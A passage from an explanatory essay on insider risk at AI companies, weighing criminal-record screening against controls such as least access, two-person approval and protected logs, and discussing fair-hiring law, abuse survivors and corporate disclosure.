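Each person with a conviction is four times as risky as someone without one, but the group accounts for only about 4% of the incidents. If the company replaced all ten with people who had no convictions, incidents would fall from 5.15 a year to 5, or one fewer every six or seven years. A measure that reduced everybody's rate by a tenth would prevent more than three times as many.

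Screening has a larger effect if people with convictions are concentrated in one team. Suppose all ten work in a team of 20 that reads abuse reports. The team should expect 0.25 incidents a year, 80% of them from people with convictions. Replacing those ten with people without convictions would cut the team's total to 0.1. Screening can therefore be worthwhile for a small, sensitive team even when it is nearly useless across the company, especially if an incident in that team would do unusual harm.

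The rates in the example are made up, but research on real insiders also suggests that a criminal record is a weak guide to who will misuse access. In *Insider Threat Study* (2005), Keeney and colleagues examined 49 people who had sabotaged the computer systems of organisations they worked for or had recently left. Thirty per cent had been arrested before, which is about the same as the share of Americans who have been arrested by the age of 23, according to a 2012 estimate by Brame and colleagues. More than half of the saboteurs no longer worked for the organisation when they attacked it, so removing access promptly would have been a better defence against many of them than checking for a criminal record.

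The risk depends as much on the job as on the person's criminal record. In *Criminal Background and Job Performance*, Minor, Persico and Weiss (2018) studied workers in sales and customer service, mostly in call centres. Employers dismissed people with criminal records for misconduct slightly more often than others, but only in sales. Those with records were also much less likely to quit. Neither job resembles work on an unreleased AI model, but the finding supports asking what a particular role would let someone do, rather than whether people with convictions make bad employees.

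### Limiting what one person can do

The two cases help show which measures would work against which kind of insider. The table entries are judgements about what each measure could have changed.

| Measure | Akhter brothers | Incident responders |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction check | Would have found the 2015 convictions if it had gone back far enough | Would probably have found nothing |
| Removing access at dismissal | Would have prevented the deletions | Would have come too late |
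| Least access | Could have kept one person from reaching so many databases | Could have kept clients' insurance limits from Martino |
| A second person's approval | Could have stopped the deletions | Could have exposed odd advice to clients |
| Logging | Could have raised an alarm after the first deletion | Would have missed private calls and attacks launched from elsewhere |

Least access means giving people only what their current task requires. This is awkward for a ransom negotiator, because knowing the client's spending limit helps in the negotiation. A colleague could hold that figure and approve each offer, but the work would take longer while the client's systems were down. An AI company can often limit access more easily. For example, an engineer improving a fraud filter can work with invented messages or with real ones that have had the names removed.

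Requiring two people to agree to a sensitive action fails if the two are friends. Opexus employed twins, and Martin joined Martino at DigitalMint after the conspiracy had begun. The company should therefore choose the pairs, change them often and keep relatives apart. For example, one person could ask to delete a database and someone from another team could approve the request.

Logs need similar protection. Muneeb allegedly asked twice in an hour how to erase them, so a company should keep a copy that the person doing the work cannot reach. Somebody also has to read the logs in time. A weekly review would have been too late to stop Muneeb, who needed less than an hour.

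DigitalMint has since adopted several controls of this kind. Its negotiators must use platforms the company can log and audit, and one of its founders oversees every negotiation, according to The Record's *Ransomware incident responder gave info to BlackCat cybercriminals during negotiations, DOJ alleges*. These controls should make it harder to repeat what Martino did, but a negotiator could still use a private phone after work. Opexus says it has extended its background checks and retrained its human resources staff. The retraining may matter more, because the company could disable accounts but disabled only one brother's.

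The simplest limit for people who have committed abuse is to interview them outside the company. An independent researcher can do this, remove identifying details and give the company a crime script. If their reaction to a new model would help, they can sit beside an employee who operates it. They would have no account of their own, and the machine would hold no real users' data. They could still remember what they saw, but they could not copy the model or search it for victims.

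### What the law allows

Employers who screen more strictly must still follow fair-hiring law. In 2012, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advised employers against rejecting everyone with a conviction. Because arrest and conviction rates differ by race, a blanket ban can be unlawful discrimination. The commission advised employers to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, and to let the applicant respond. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give this type of discrimination claim low priority, but employers can still face private lawsuits and claims under state law.

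California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, generally forbids employers to ask about convictions before making a conditional offer. An employer that then wants to withdraw the offer must assess the individual case. The state also limits how far back background-check companies can report, usually to seven years, so an ordinary Californian employer may not be able to run a ten-year check like Opexus's.

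In England and Wales, a prison sentence of between one and four years normally becomes "spent" four years after it ends, and most employers may not then hold it against an applicant. The rule has exceptions for certain serious offences and for sensitive work, such as jobs with children. An AI company should not assume that such an exception covers its staff just because they handle abuse reports.

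Role-specific vetting fits these laws better than a general ban. A company can reasonably refuse to let someone with a recent conviction for sexual offences read reports of sexual abuse, and still employ them to test billing software. It would need to record the reason for each restriction and review the restriction over time. It should also vet people again when they move to a more sensitive role, whether or not they have a conviction.

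### People who have suffered abuse

None of this justifies treating survivors of abuse as an insider risk, because a conviction is evidence of something the person chose to do and having been abused is not.

*A Prospective Examination of Whether Childhood Sexual Abuse Predicts Subsequent Sexual Offending* (Widom and Massey, 2015) tests the usual argument for suspicion, that abused people go on to abuse others. The study followed 908 children with documented abuse or neglect, and 667 similar children without it, into middle age. The great majority of those who had suffered abuse or neglect were never arrested for a sex crime, though they were about twice as likely to be arrested for one as the comparison group. For victims of sexual abuse in particular, the difference amounted to so few cases that it could have been due to chance. Arrests for sex crimes are also very weak evidence of whether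 someone would steal a model or leak a report.

Screening for past abuse would also do harm. Survivors would have a reason to hide their history, and the company would lose people who understand what its reporting system gets wrong. Rejecting someone because abuse left them with post-traumatic stress disorder could also break disability law.

An abuser may still pressure a survivor for information from work, for example by threatening to release a private picture. But the abuser is the source of that risk, and other employees can face similar pressure because of a debt, an affair or a relative abroad. A company can give all employees a confidential way to report threats without losing their jobs.

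### What AI companies disclose

AI companies publish very little about whether they employ or consult people who have committed abuse. OpenAI has said in job advertisements that it will consider applicants with arrest or conviction records, as fair-chance laws require, but that a criminal history may count against them for jobs that involve protecting confidential information. In its 2023 call for outside red teamers, OpenAI listed child safety, cybersecurity and persuasion among the areas of expertise it wanted, but did not say whether experience of committing a crime would count as expertise or rule an applicant out.

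Companies have good reasons not to name former offenders they employ, since publicity could endanger them or end their chances of another job. They could still publish which levels of access are open to people with relevant convictions, who makes the decision and how often they review it. They could also report how many people with convictions they employ, how many serious insider incidents they had each year and how many of those involved someone with a known conviction. With these figures, outsiders could replace the invented rates of 2% and 0.5% with real ones.
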